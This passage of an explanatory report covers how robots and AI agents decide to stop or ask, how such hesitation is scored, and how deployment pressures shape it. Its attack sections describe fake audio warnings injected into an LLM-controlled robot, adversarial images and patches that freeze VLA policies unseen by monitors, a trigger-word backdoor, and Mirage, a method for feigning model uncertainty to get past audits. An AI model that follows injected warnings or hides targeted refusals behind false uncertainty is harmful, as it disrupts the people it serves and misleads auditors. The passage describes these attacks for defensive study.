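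The timing of a robot's question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) varied when software agents received missing information. Information about the goal helped only if it arrived in about the first 10% of a task, while information about the inputs could still help about halfway through. The later the answer came, the more computing the agent had wasted. A robot may also have to undo physical work, so a test should record how far into the task it was when it asked.

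A score should also include what happens after the robot declines. Suppose robot B misunderstands the answers to 10% of its questions and makes an error each time. Each question then adds an extra penalty of 1 on average, so the highest acceptable penalty for asking in the original test falls from 2.67 to 1.67.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), a plain "yes" settled 97.5% of the cases in which a software agent had only asked for permission, but it was much less reliable for mixed questions. Some tests leave the agent no chance to recover. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examined BFCL, a leaderboard for software agents in which the simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers a second question. BFCL gives no credit for asking, even though it includes matching tasks in which agents should act or hold back.

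### A small controlled test

*Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports several of these quantities separately. In its simulated grid world, a language model turns an instruction into a goal, and a planner works out how to reach it. The instructions can be normal, ambiguous, conflicting, invalid or empty.

The paper measures how often the agent acts on normal instructions and how often it wrongly commits to a goal on uncertain ones. It also counts the tokens (pieces of text) that the language model processes, to measure how much computing the agent uses. It uses a set of calibration examples to choose the confidence cut-off that lets the agent act on the most normal instructions while keeping the wrong-commit rate below 5%, even at the upper end of that rate's statistical uncertainty.

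On new test runs, the wrong-commit rate stayed below 5% with the language models Gemma and Qwen, but not with Llama. An alternative method that queried the language model at every step used orders of magnitude more tokens without deciding any better when to act. This waste would not have shown up in a score that left out computation.

Llama's failure shows why the final test needs fresh examples. When a team tries many cut-offs, one may pass by luck. The calibration set also has to be large enough. Even if the agent makes no wrong commitments, a team needs 59 uncertain instructions to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

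### Ask-F1, a score for questions

Software researchers have also developed a score for the questions an agent asks. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured information the agent needs, leaving three to five gaps in each. The agent discovers the gaps as it works and can ask a simulated person about them.

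Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. The score is

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, the top model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.67, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the original paper, scored 38.33. These scores seem to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, not Ask-F1.

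Ask-F1 would be useful for robots, but if each useful question resolves one gap, it implicitly penalizes a needless question as much as a missed gap. A standard weighted version of F1 can penalize the two differently. With Derner's ratio, which counts a missed abstention five times as heavily as a needless question, the agent that asked 50 questions would score 32% instead of 14.5%.

Ask-F1 also depends on how common ambiguity is. If each ambiguous command counts as one gap, robot B scores 80% on the original test but 46% if 5% of commands are ambiguous, even though it behaves the same way. Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent refrains from asking questions when an instruction is complete.

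Ask-F1 also does not measure delay or the total burden on the person. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on vague business requests, therefore reports the number of irrelevant questions and the number of exchanges the agent needs alongside Ask-F1.

### What a test report should state

A test report should give the counts behind any overall score, so that operators can weight the outcomes themselves. It should also describe the prompt and the surrounding software. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, gave the coding agent Codex stronger instructions to ask for help, and the share of tasks it solved within three attempts rose from 7% to 53%. A report that named only the model would leave most of that difference unexplained.

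The table shows a minimum report for robot B, with invented figures for waiting and recovery.

| What to state | Robot B |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Model version, prompt, cut-off and how the team chose it, number of runs |
| Commands tested | 80 clear, 20 ambiguous |
| Commands expected in use | 5% ambiguous, with the source of the estimate |
| Clear commands | Acted on 70, with 2 errors; declined 10 |
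| Ambiguous commands | Acted on 0; declined 20 |
| How it declined | Asked 30 questions before moving |
| Waiting | 60 seconds on average, 300 at most |
| After the answer | 27 tasks completed, 3 errors |
| Prices | Error 10; question 0.1, plus 0.01 per second |
| Cost per 100 commands in the test | 71 (robot A: 100) |
| Cost per 100 commands in expected use | 52 (robot A: 44) |

Robot B does better on the test but would be the worse choice in use, where it would ask many needless questions. The report should also include the uncertainty in its counts. Robot B missed no abstentions in 20 ambiguous commands, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

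## How can an attacker exploit a robot's caution?

If some condition reliably makes a robot stop, anyone who can create that condition can stop the robot. Robot B in the previous section asked a question whenever a command was ambiguous, so a person could keep it from working by giving it ambiguous commands. Security researchers call this denial of service, a term they also use for flooding a website with traffic so that nobody else can reach it.

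An attacker can exploit a robot's caution simply by getting in its way. *美国男子伸脚、跳跃 反复逼停无人驾驶出租车* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网, describes a man in Austin, Texas, who stood in the road, stuck out a foot and jumped in front of a driverless Tesla Cybercab. The car braked hard repeatedly and finally stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on. A car should brake for a person in the road, so it is hard to see how a software change could stop this from working without endangering other pedestrians.

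A stop caused on purpose can also do more harm than an accidental one. An operator who uses Chow's rule would probably base the penalty for stopping on the harm done by an average stop, but an attacker can choose the worst time and place, such as the road outside a fire station.

This section is about attacks that stop a robot. Other attacks make the robot's computer work harder, so that it responds late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys both kinds but keeps them separate, because an attack can stop a robot without adding any computation.

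### Objects beside the road

In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues made the first systematic study of driving software that stops needlessly. They tested the code that decides whether to stop, go or change lanes in two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one of Autoware, both open-source driving systems. They assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the car, only leave ordinary objects near the road or walk or drive nearby.

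A needless stop was hard to define, since a car should stop for a box in its lane. The testing tool, PlanFuzz, uses rules such as "if every stationary object is outside the lane, the car should keep going". It generates scenes that meet a rule's condition, runs the driving code on them, and keeps varying the scenes that bring the code closest to a decision to stop. The code receives the true position and size of every object, so camera errors can't cause a needless stop.

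PlanFuzz found nine flaws, with at least one in each version. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from ever changing lanes, and one could cause an emergency stop. The triggers included cardboard boxes and parked bicycles entirely off the road. Starting from suitable scenes, PlanFuzz found a flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

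One of the nine was probably a programming bug, and the rest came from deliberate caution. Apollo, for example, kept a fixed 0.4 metres away from any stationary obstacle. In a lane 2.7 metres wide with objects just beyond both edges, that leaves 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the software treated the empty lane as blocked.

In a simulation, a car running Autoware was still waiting in front of roadside boxes after about 30 minutes, and its code had no way to start it again. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand past a box and a trash can beside a marked lane, then ran Autoware on the recording, and it decided to stop in every frame. These flaws may have been fixed, and commercial fleets use other software, but any planner with fixed safety margins could have similar ones.

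### Cones on robotaxis

The best-known attack on real cars required no knowledge of software. In 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars in San Francisco. The group opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's taxi services (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). MPR News' *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes one car that flashed its side lights and then sat still. The group did this dozens of times over a few months, and a car would not move until someone removed the cone (Urban@UW, 2023, *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars*).

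KQED reported that neither company answered questions about why a cone disables its cars. The cone may block a sensor, or the software may treat it as the edge of a closed road. In either case, stopping is a sensible first response. A human driver would then get out and remove the cone in a few seconds, but a driverless car has to wait for somebody to come.

People still use cones this way. Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, and a man there has been pulling his car in front of its robotaxis, trapping them with cones and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf reports about 30 eggings in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The district attorney's office is not pressing charges because it found no damage, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. Waymo put its total cost at about $2,000, which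 probably leaves out the time passengers and other drivers lost.

Wan and colleagues predicted that attackers might have political or commercial motives. The San Francisco activists told KSL TV (*San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*) that they wanted regulators to listen to the people affected. The Denver man's motive is unknown, though his car is registered to a company that provides cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

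### Spoken warnings

A robot that listens for instructions can also hear false warnings from an attacker. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot controlled by a vision-language model. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, the user's instruction and a transcript of the microphone's audio. The attack added a short safety warning to the transcript. An attacker would need a way to make the robot hear the warning, but would not need access to the model.

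With no defence, the four models stopped for between 9.6% and 40.4% of the warnings. They stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials without a warning.

This is hard to fix because a robot should stop when someone shouts a warning, and a transcript doesn't show whether the voice came from a worker or a hidden loudspeaker. Steinberg and Gal tried six instructions that told the models to be more careful with audio. The table gives averages over the four models for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also counts false alerts to a person and replies that only acknowledge the warning when the robot should be continuing its task.

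| Instruction to the model | Stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust audio (no defence) | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check audio against the picture | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through a four-step check | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

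The last two instructions prevented most of the stops, but much of the disruption remained. When told to treat audio as unreliable, the Qwen model stopped in only 10% of attacks, but in another 88% it used up its turn saying that it had noted the warning and would ignore it. Those add up to disruption in 98% of attacks, which was 31.5 percentage points more than without an attack. This implies that the instruction made Qwen stall in about two-thirds of trials even without an attack, though other figures in the paper are lower.

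The same instruction also made the robot unsafe. All four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

Removing Qwen's safety training barely changed how often it stopped: the altered version stopped for 14.5% of warnings, compared with 13.8% for the original. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the weakness comes from following instructions in general. They put each warning straight into the transcript, so their results cover only the model's decisions. A real attack would also have to work despite background noise and transcription errors.

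### Frozen robots that have not abstained

Attackers can also bypass the planner and freeze the VLA policy that produces the movements. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this by making small changes to the camera image. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the model but can't see or change the user's instruction.

In tests of three policies on images from simulated tasks, the attack froze OpenVLA with 95.4% of the altered images, SpatialVLA with 73.3% and π0 with 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. The attack changed no pixel by more than about 1.6% of the brightness range. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA with 8.3% of images and never froze the other two.

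The attacker needs full knowledge of the model, which is easier to get because all three policies are public. But a robot's owner may have trained the public version further, and the attacker would still need access to the camera feed.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) avoids the second problem with a printed patch. A real robot arm moved to a set position and stayed still while the patch was in view, resumed its task when someone removed the patch, and stopped again when it came back. In simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed every time if the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Without that knowledge, the failure rate was 79.3% with physical patches. But OpenVLA also failed 39.5% of the time with a harmless patch, so the attack accounts for only about half of the 79.3%.

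An attacker with access to the training data could train a robot to freeze on cue. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), the SmolVLA policy learned from a few corrupted demonstrations to move the arm to one fixed position whenever a trigger word appeared in the instruction. The arm worked normally without the word, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

A frozen arm looks like one that has abstained, but its software never compared acting with declining. A robot that abstains can still ask a question, start a fallback or act on a better instruction, whereas a frozen policy does nothing and does not respond to new instructions. It would still have received full marks for holding still in Jang and colleagues' test.

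A freeze can also look like normal standby, because an arm that has finished its task or is waiting for the next one doesn't move either. The policy's output looks normal too, because FreezeVLA makes SpatialVLA and π0 produce the signal that ends a sequence of movements, and makes OpenVLA produce its ordinary "do nothing" signal. Wang and colleagues warn that safety monitors could therefore miss the attack while a person assumes that nothing is wrong. The freeze also tends to last, because a camera that doesn't move keeps capturing much the same view.

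A monitor could catch many freezes by checking whether the arm has stopped without finishing its task or reporting a reason. It would have to check the task itself, for example by detecting whether the cup has moved, because the policy's own signal would suggest the task was done.

### Making a robot harder to stop

Making a robot stop less readily is rarely a worthwhile defence against fake warnings if some warnings are real. Suppose ignoring a real warning causes a loss of 1,000 and each stop causes a loss of 10. The robot should then stop whenever a warning has more than a 1% chance of being real. Ignoring warnings would become the better choice only if an attacker faked more than 99 for every real one, and by then false stops would be causing a loss of 990 for each real danger. An operator therefore gains more by making warnings harder to fake or by reducing the loss from each stop.

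Warnings are harder to fake when a robot can check them against its sensors. In Steinberg and Gal's simulation, a warning about a spill on the floor stopped the robot 2.4% of the time, probably because the picture showed no spill. A warning about a fault inside the motor, which no camera could check, stopped it 10.9% of the time. A temperature sensor in the motor would let the robot check for such a fault.

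But a robot that waits for its sensors to agree will miss more real hazards. If two sensors each detect 95% of hazards independently, only about 90% of hazards will trigger both, so the robot will miss nearly twice as many as it would with one sensor. The sources also have to be independent. Adding a second, different warning made all four models stop more often, apparently because they treated it as confirmation, even though both warnings came from the same microphone.

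A limit on holding time would keep a false alarm from stopping a robot forever. Apollo already had time limits at stop signs, but Wan and colleagues found that parked bicycles could still hold the car there indefinitely. A robot that resumes when time runs out may move while a child is still behind it. Someone like the man in Austin can also trigger another stop.

When time runs out, the robot could call a person instead, but attackers can exploit this too. If an operator spends 60 seconds on each request, 60 false alarms an hour would take up all the operator's time, and genuine requests would have to wait. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which corrupted training data made a classifier decline many cases and pass them to people. Steinberg and Gal write that operators who receive many false alerts learn to ignore them.

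Staged fallbacks make each stop less disruptive. Wan and colleagues suggest that a car could reduce its safety margin as it slows. In Apollo's narrow lane, a margin of 0.25 metres at walking pace would leave 2.2 metres, just enough for the car to creep past. They caution that developers may have tuned the existing margins for safety, and that the right margin depends on the vehicle and the road. But a robot that slows down before it stops will take longer to stop when the danger is real. And if the stages always come in the same order, as they do when a drone loses its link, an attacker can predict what the robot will do next.

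Steinberg and Gal recommend separate alarms, so that the language model doesn't decide how to respond to a warning. Their suggestions include hardware that can stop the robot directly, a dedicated hazard detector, and a system that recognises the speaker's voice before the speech is transcribed. They did not test any of these. Telling the model to obey only registered voices achieved little, because it can't recognise a voice from text.

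Proper voice recognition would work better, but then a visitor who saw a child in danger couldn't stop the robot by shouting. One compromise is to let an unknown voice slow the robot while it looks around, and to add an emergency button that anyone can press. People could misuse the button, but only by walking up to each robot, whereas an attacker who took over an online transcription service could send false warnings to a whole fleet.

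### When the operator only pretends to be unsure

Rabanser and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different attacker, the company that runs the system. A lender that refused certain applicants outright might attract a regulator's attention. It could instead lower its model's confidence in their cases, then send the applicants to a slow review that many would abandon. A drone company could do the same to a neighbourhood it didn't want to serve. Its drones would keep flying back without delivering, and the company would record uncertain drop points as the reason.

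Rabanser and colleagues developed a training method called Mirage to show that this is possible. It trains the model as usual on most cases, but for the targeted group it trains the model to give the right answer a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/C and each wrong answer (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of possible answers. With two patios and ε = 0.2, the right patio gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still picks the right patio, but a drone that needs 80% confidence won't deliver.

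Testing the model's accuracy would not expose Mirage. In an experiment with loan data, Mirage targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it.

Their remedy, Confidential Guardian, checks calibration instead, because Mirage makes the model much less confident than its accuracy justifies. An auditor runs the model on reference cases with known answers, groups them by confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. Averaging over all cases would hide most of the problem, because the targeted applicants made up only 2.2% of the loan data. Mirage raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap at the targeted confidence level was 11.4 points.

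A dishonest company could also give the auditor false confidence figures, and an honest one may want to keep its model secret. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data. The company proves that the figures came from its actual model and that every gap is below the auditor's limit.

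The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, so the auditor needs some idea of who that might be. A model can also fail the audit by accident, since poor calibration is common. And the proof is slow for models that use images. On a laptop it took 0.42 seconds per loan case, but Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per picture for a model that judges age from faces. At that rate, auditing a drone's software on 1,000 pictures would take almost four days.

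A drone company could also pass the audit and still avoid a neighbourhood. It could require more confidence there than elsewhere, or keep such poor maps of the area that its software's confidence was genuinely low. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare how often the drones decline in each neighbourhood and find out why.

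## How does deployment punish or suppress stopping and asking?

A company that runs a fleet usually has more reason to suppress its robots' stops and questions than to add unnecessary ones. Each stop loses time, each question occupies an employee, and people stuck behind a stopped machine complain. Robot software is already biased towards acting before deployment, because training demonstrations leave out examples of staying still and success rates count lucky guesses as successes. Driverless cars provide the best evidence of what deployment adds, because they stop in public and regulators record the stops.

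### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant, who is a Waymo employee, to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because the power had also failed at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of them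 the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams that had nothing to do with dark signals. The cars averaged about two stops each, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, was counting stops rather than cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

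Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop was at a dark signal, the cars crossed more than four dark signals for each long stop. So the software could usually handle a dark signal, and the trouble came from too many cars asking for confirmation at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

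Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It began sending all its cars an update with information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

### Why rare questions arrive together

Suppose each of 800 cars sends a question in 1% of minutes, and the remote team can answer 20 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, the questions have unrelated causes, such as a double-parked truck or a misplaced cone. The team receives an average of 8 questions a minute, and it receives more than 20 in fewer than one minute in 10,000.

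In a power cut, most of the questions have the same cause. If each moving car now asks in 5% of minutes, 800 cars send 40 questions a minute, twice as many as the team can answer. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue stops growing when it reaches 400 cars, half the fleet. The 400 cars still moving then send 20 questions a minute, which the team can keep up with, but each car that asks waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

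To reveal this problem, a test would have to include the whole fleet and the people who answer its requests. In a test of one car, asking once every 20 minutes of driving would seem reasonable.

Doubling the remote team would clear the queue, but the extra staff would have little to do on most days. Reducing the questions to 2% of minutes would also clear it, and may be easier because the questions are all about the same power cut and one person can tell the whole fleet about it. According to Waymo's filing, a sudden rise in questions about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests.

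Cars can become more decisive in two ways. A car that knows about the power cut has better grounds for treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, so it can ask less often without taking more risk. A company can also have its cars accept a higher chance of error before they ask. Waymo's description of its update fits the first, but it has not published how often its cars asked or made mistakes before and after, so outsiders can't rule out the second. Accepting somewhat more risk may have been justified that evening, since asking is worthwhile less often when answers take longer.

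The cars also needed something better to do while they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues for a minimum standard for the condition in which a driverless car may come to rest. He adds that the industry's automation scale should arguably rate a car as less automated if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote team may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its software treats every request separately.

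A failed network would have made the wait even longer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. An earthquake could cut off both power and communications, and a car waiting for an answer would then need a time limit and somewhere to pull over.

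### Emergency crews behind stopped cars

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three emergencies that day in which a Waymo car got in the way. At 2:20 pm, firefighters reached the burning substation, found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it before more crews could get through. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car fully blocked the street in front of a later fire crew. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

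Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Meanwhile, the city's 911 service received about 40% more calls than on an average day. The confirmation requests were meant to prevent crashes, but the resulting stops took up the time of people busy with other emergencies.

Suspending the rides did not immediately clear the streets. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

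These figures are probably too low, because city staff had more urgent work than recording stopped cars. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. However, SFMTA concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records, and most of the 911 calls did not involve driverless cars.

The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that expand as each fleet grows, and to make companies test them with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety issue that new rules should address. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised for the disruption and agreed that first responders had to move its cars too often. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

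San Francisco had a similar problem with robotaxis seven months after the power cut. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) describes how dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Tow trucks removed several whose batteries had run flat. One resident reported sitting in traffic for two hours, and some people got out of their cars to yell at the empty robotaxis.

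The traffic around these cars had stopped too, so there is no sign that uncertainty made them stop. But a car uses energy while it waits, whatever the reason. Suppose its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts. Two hours in a jam would use 6 kilowatt-hours, a small part of a full charge but perhaps all that remains at the end of a busy evening. If so, the car could not drive home or pull over, and someone would have to tow it.

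### The Uber car that waited to brake

Stopped cars annoy people, so developers have a reason to suppress needless stops. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a mechanism for suppressing such stops killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the mechanism worked.

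Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster change in braking than the software normally allowed. It then suppressed the braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the person in the driver's seat could take over. The software did not alert that person when the delay began.

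Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms would have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

The table shows what happened in Tempe.

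| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software detected | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle outside its path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown, static object outside its path | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Kept going |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle outside its path | Kept going |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object partly in its path | Planned to steer around it |
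| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in its path | Began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle in its path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator took the wheel |

Most of the time available to react had passed before the delay began. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

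The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from 43 mph at the software's braking limit takes about 27 metres, so the software could no longer have prevented the collision. Braking at that limit immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of the actual 39. The delay therefore did the most harm in combination with the other limits on braking.

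The NTSB similarly accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable in a system under development, since such systems make false alarms, but it objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, which removed a layer of protection. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the state's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

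Uber had also weakened the other safeguards that could have made up for the delay. It had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video of the operators. Uber relied on the operator to catch real emergencies during the delay, but people are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

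News reports suggest that Uber was also under commercial pressure. Streetsblog (2018) relayed a report, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had tuned its braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cited a journalist who said that Uber was rushing to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year, and that needless braking makes a ride less comfortable. The NTSB's report confirms the concern about false alarms but not the deadline.

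Uber later removed the delay in stages and let the car brake hard even if a crash was unavoidable. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered its top test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and was testing on a one-mile loop. The result therefore doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at higher speeds. In a simulation of the crash with software from six months later, the car recognised the pedestrian and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The earlier braking came mainly from better recognition and prediction, which let a car brake early without braking for more false alarms.

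### The November 2026 recalls

In November 2026, Waymo got into trouble because its cars went ahead when they should have stopped. Between 1 October and 6 November, they were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later.

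The day after those three incidents, a Waymo car came up behind police who were weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic. It tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide.

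Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes, from which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, so it was keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. The cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that happened after a car followed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars for this problem on 6 November.

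No evidence found so far links either recall to the update that made Waymo's cars more decisive at dark traffic signals. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the update came almost a year earlier and Waymo has since changed its software and expanded its service. The recall notice describes a failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes. A car that doesn't recognise a closure has no reason to ask for help with it, so making the car less ready to ask would make no difference.

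The hand-signal problem may have more to do with memory. An officer's order to stop still applies when a truck drives between the officer and the car, but a car that acts only on what it can see at the moment may start moving again. Uber's software had a related weakness when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. To tell whether the hand-signal problem is linked to the dark-signal update, we would need to know how often the cars asked for help at closures and hand-directed intersections before and after the update.

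Fixing a missed stop can also take more than one attempt. Federal regulators are investigating whether a late-2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Waymo issued an earlier recall after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

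### When the remote assistant is wrong

Asking a person doesn't always prevent such mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, and might have stopped if it hadn't asked for help.

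Waymo says its assistants give advice, which the car can reject. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus case shows this safeguard can fail. The car requests advice because it is uncertain, and that uncertainty may also prevent it from recognising bad advice.

The report suggests two reasons for the error, a slow connection and an assistant without a US driver's licence. No direct evidence supports either. About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, and they need a local licence but not a US one. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad. That seems too short to explain a mistake about a bus that has already stopped, though a stop sign can swing out while the assistant is deciding.

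One case doesn't show how often assistants are wrong, and the companies make this hard to find out. All seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Regulators could start by requiring companies to report the number of requests, how long each took and the share of answers that were wrong.

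### The pressure to ask less

The number of people available to answer limits how often cars can ask. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Two weeks later, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the same ratio.

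At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo provides about 2,400 rides an hour. If each ride led to one question that took a minute to answer, about 40 of the 70 agents would be busy all the time. At two questions per ride, 70 agents would not be enough, even if rides were spread evenly over day and night. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, and keeping the same ratio of agents to cars would take about 105 agents. The alternative is to make the cars ask less often as the fleet grows, which is safe only if their software improves fast enough.

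Stopping also reduces the number of rides a fleet can give. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts Waymo's driverless rides in California at about 51,000 a day in September. An extra ten seconds of hesitation per ride would add up to about 140 hours of car time a day. No published evidence shows that Waymo has compromised safety to save that time, but any company in its position would notice the loss.

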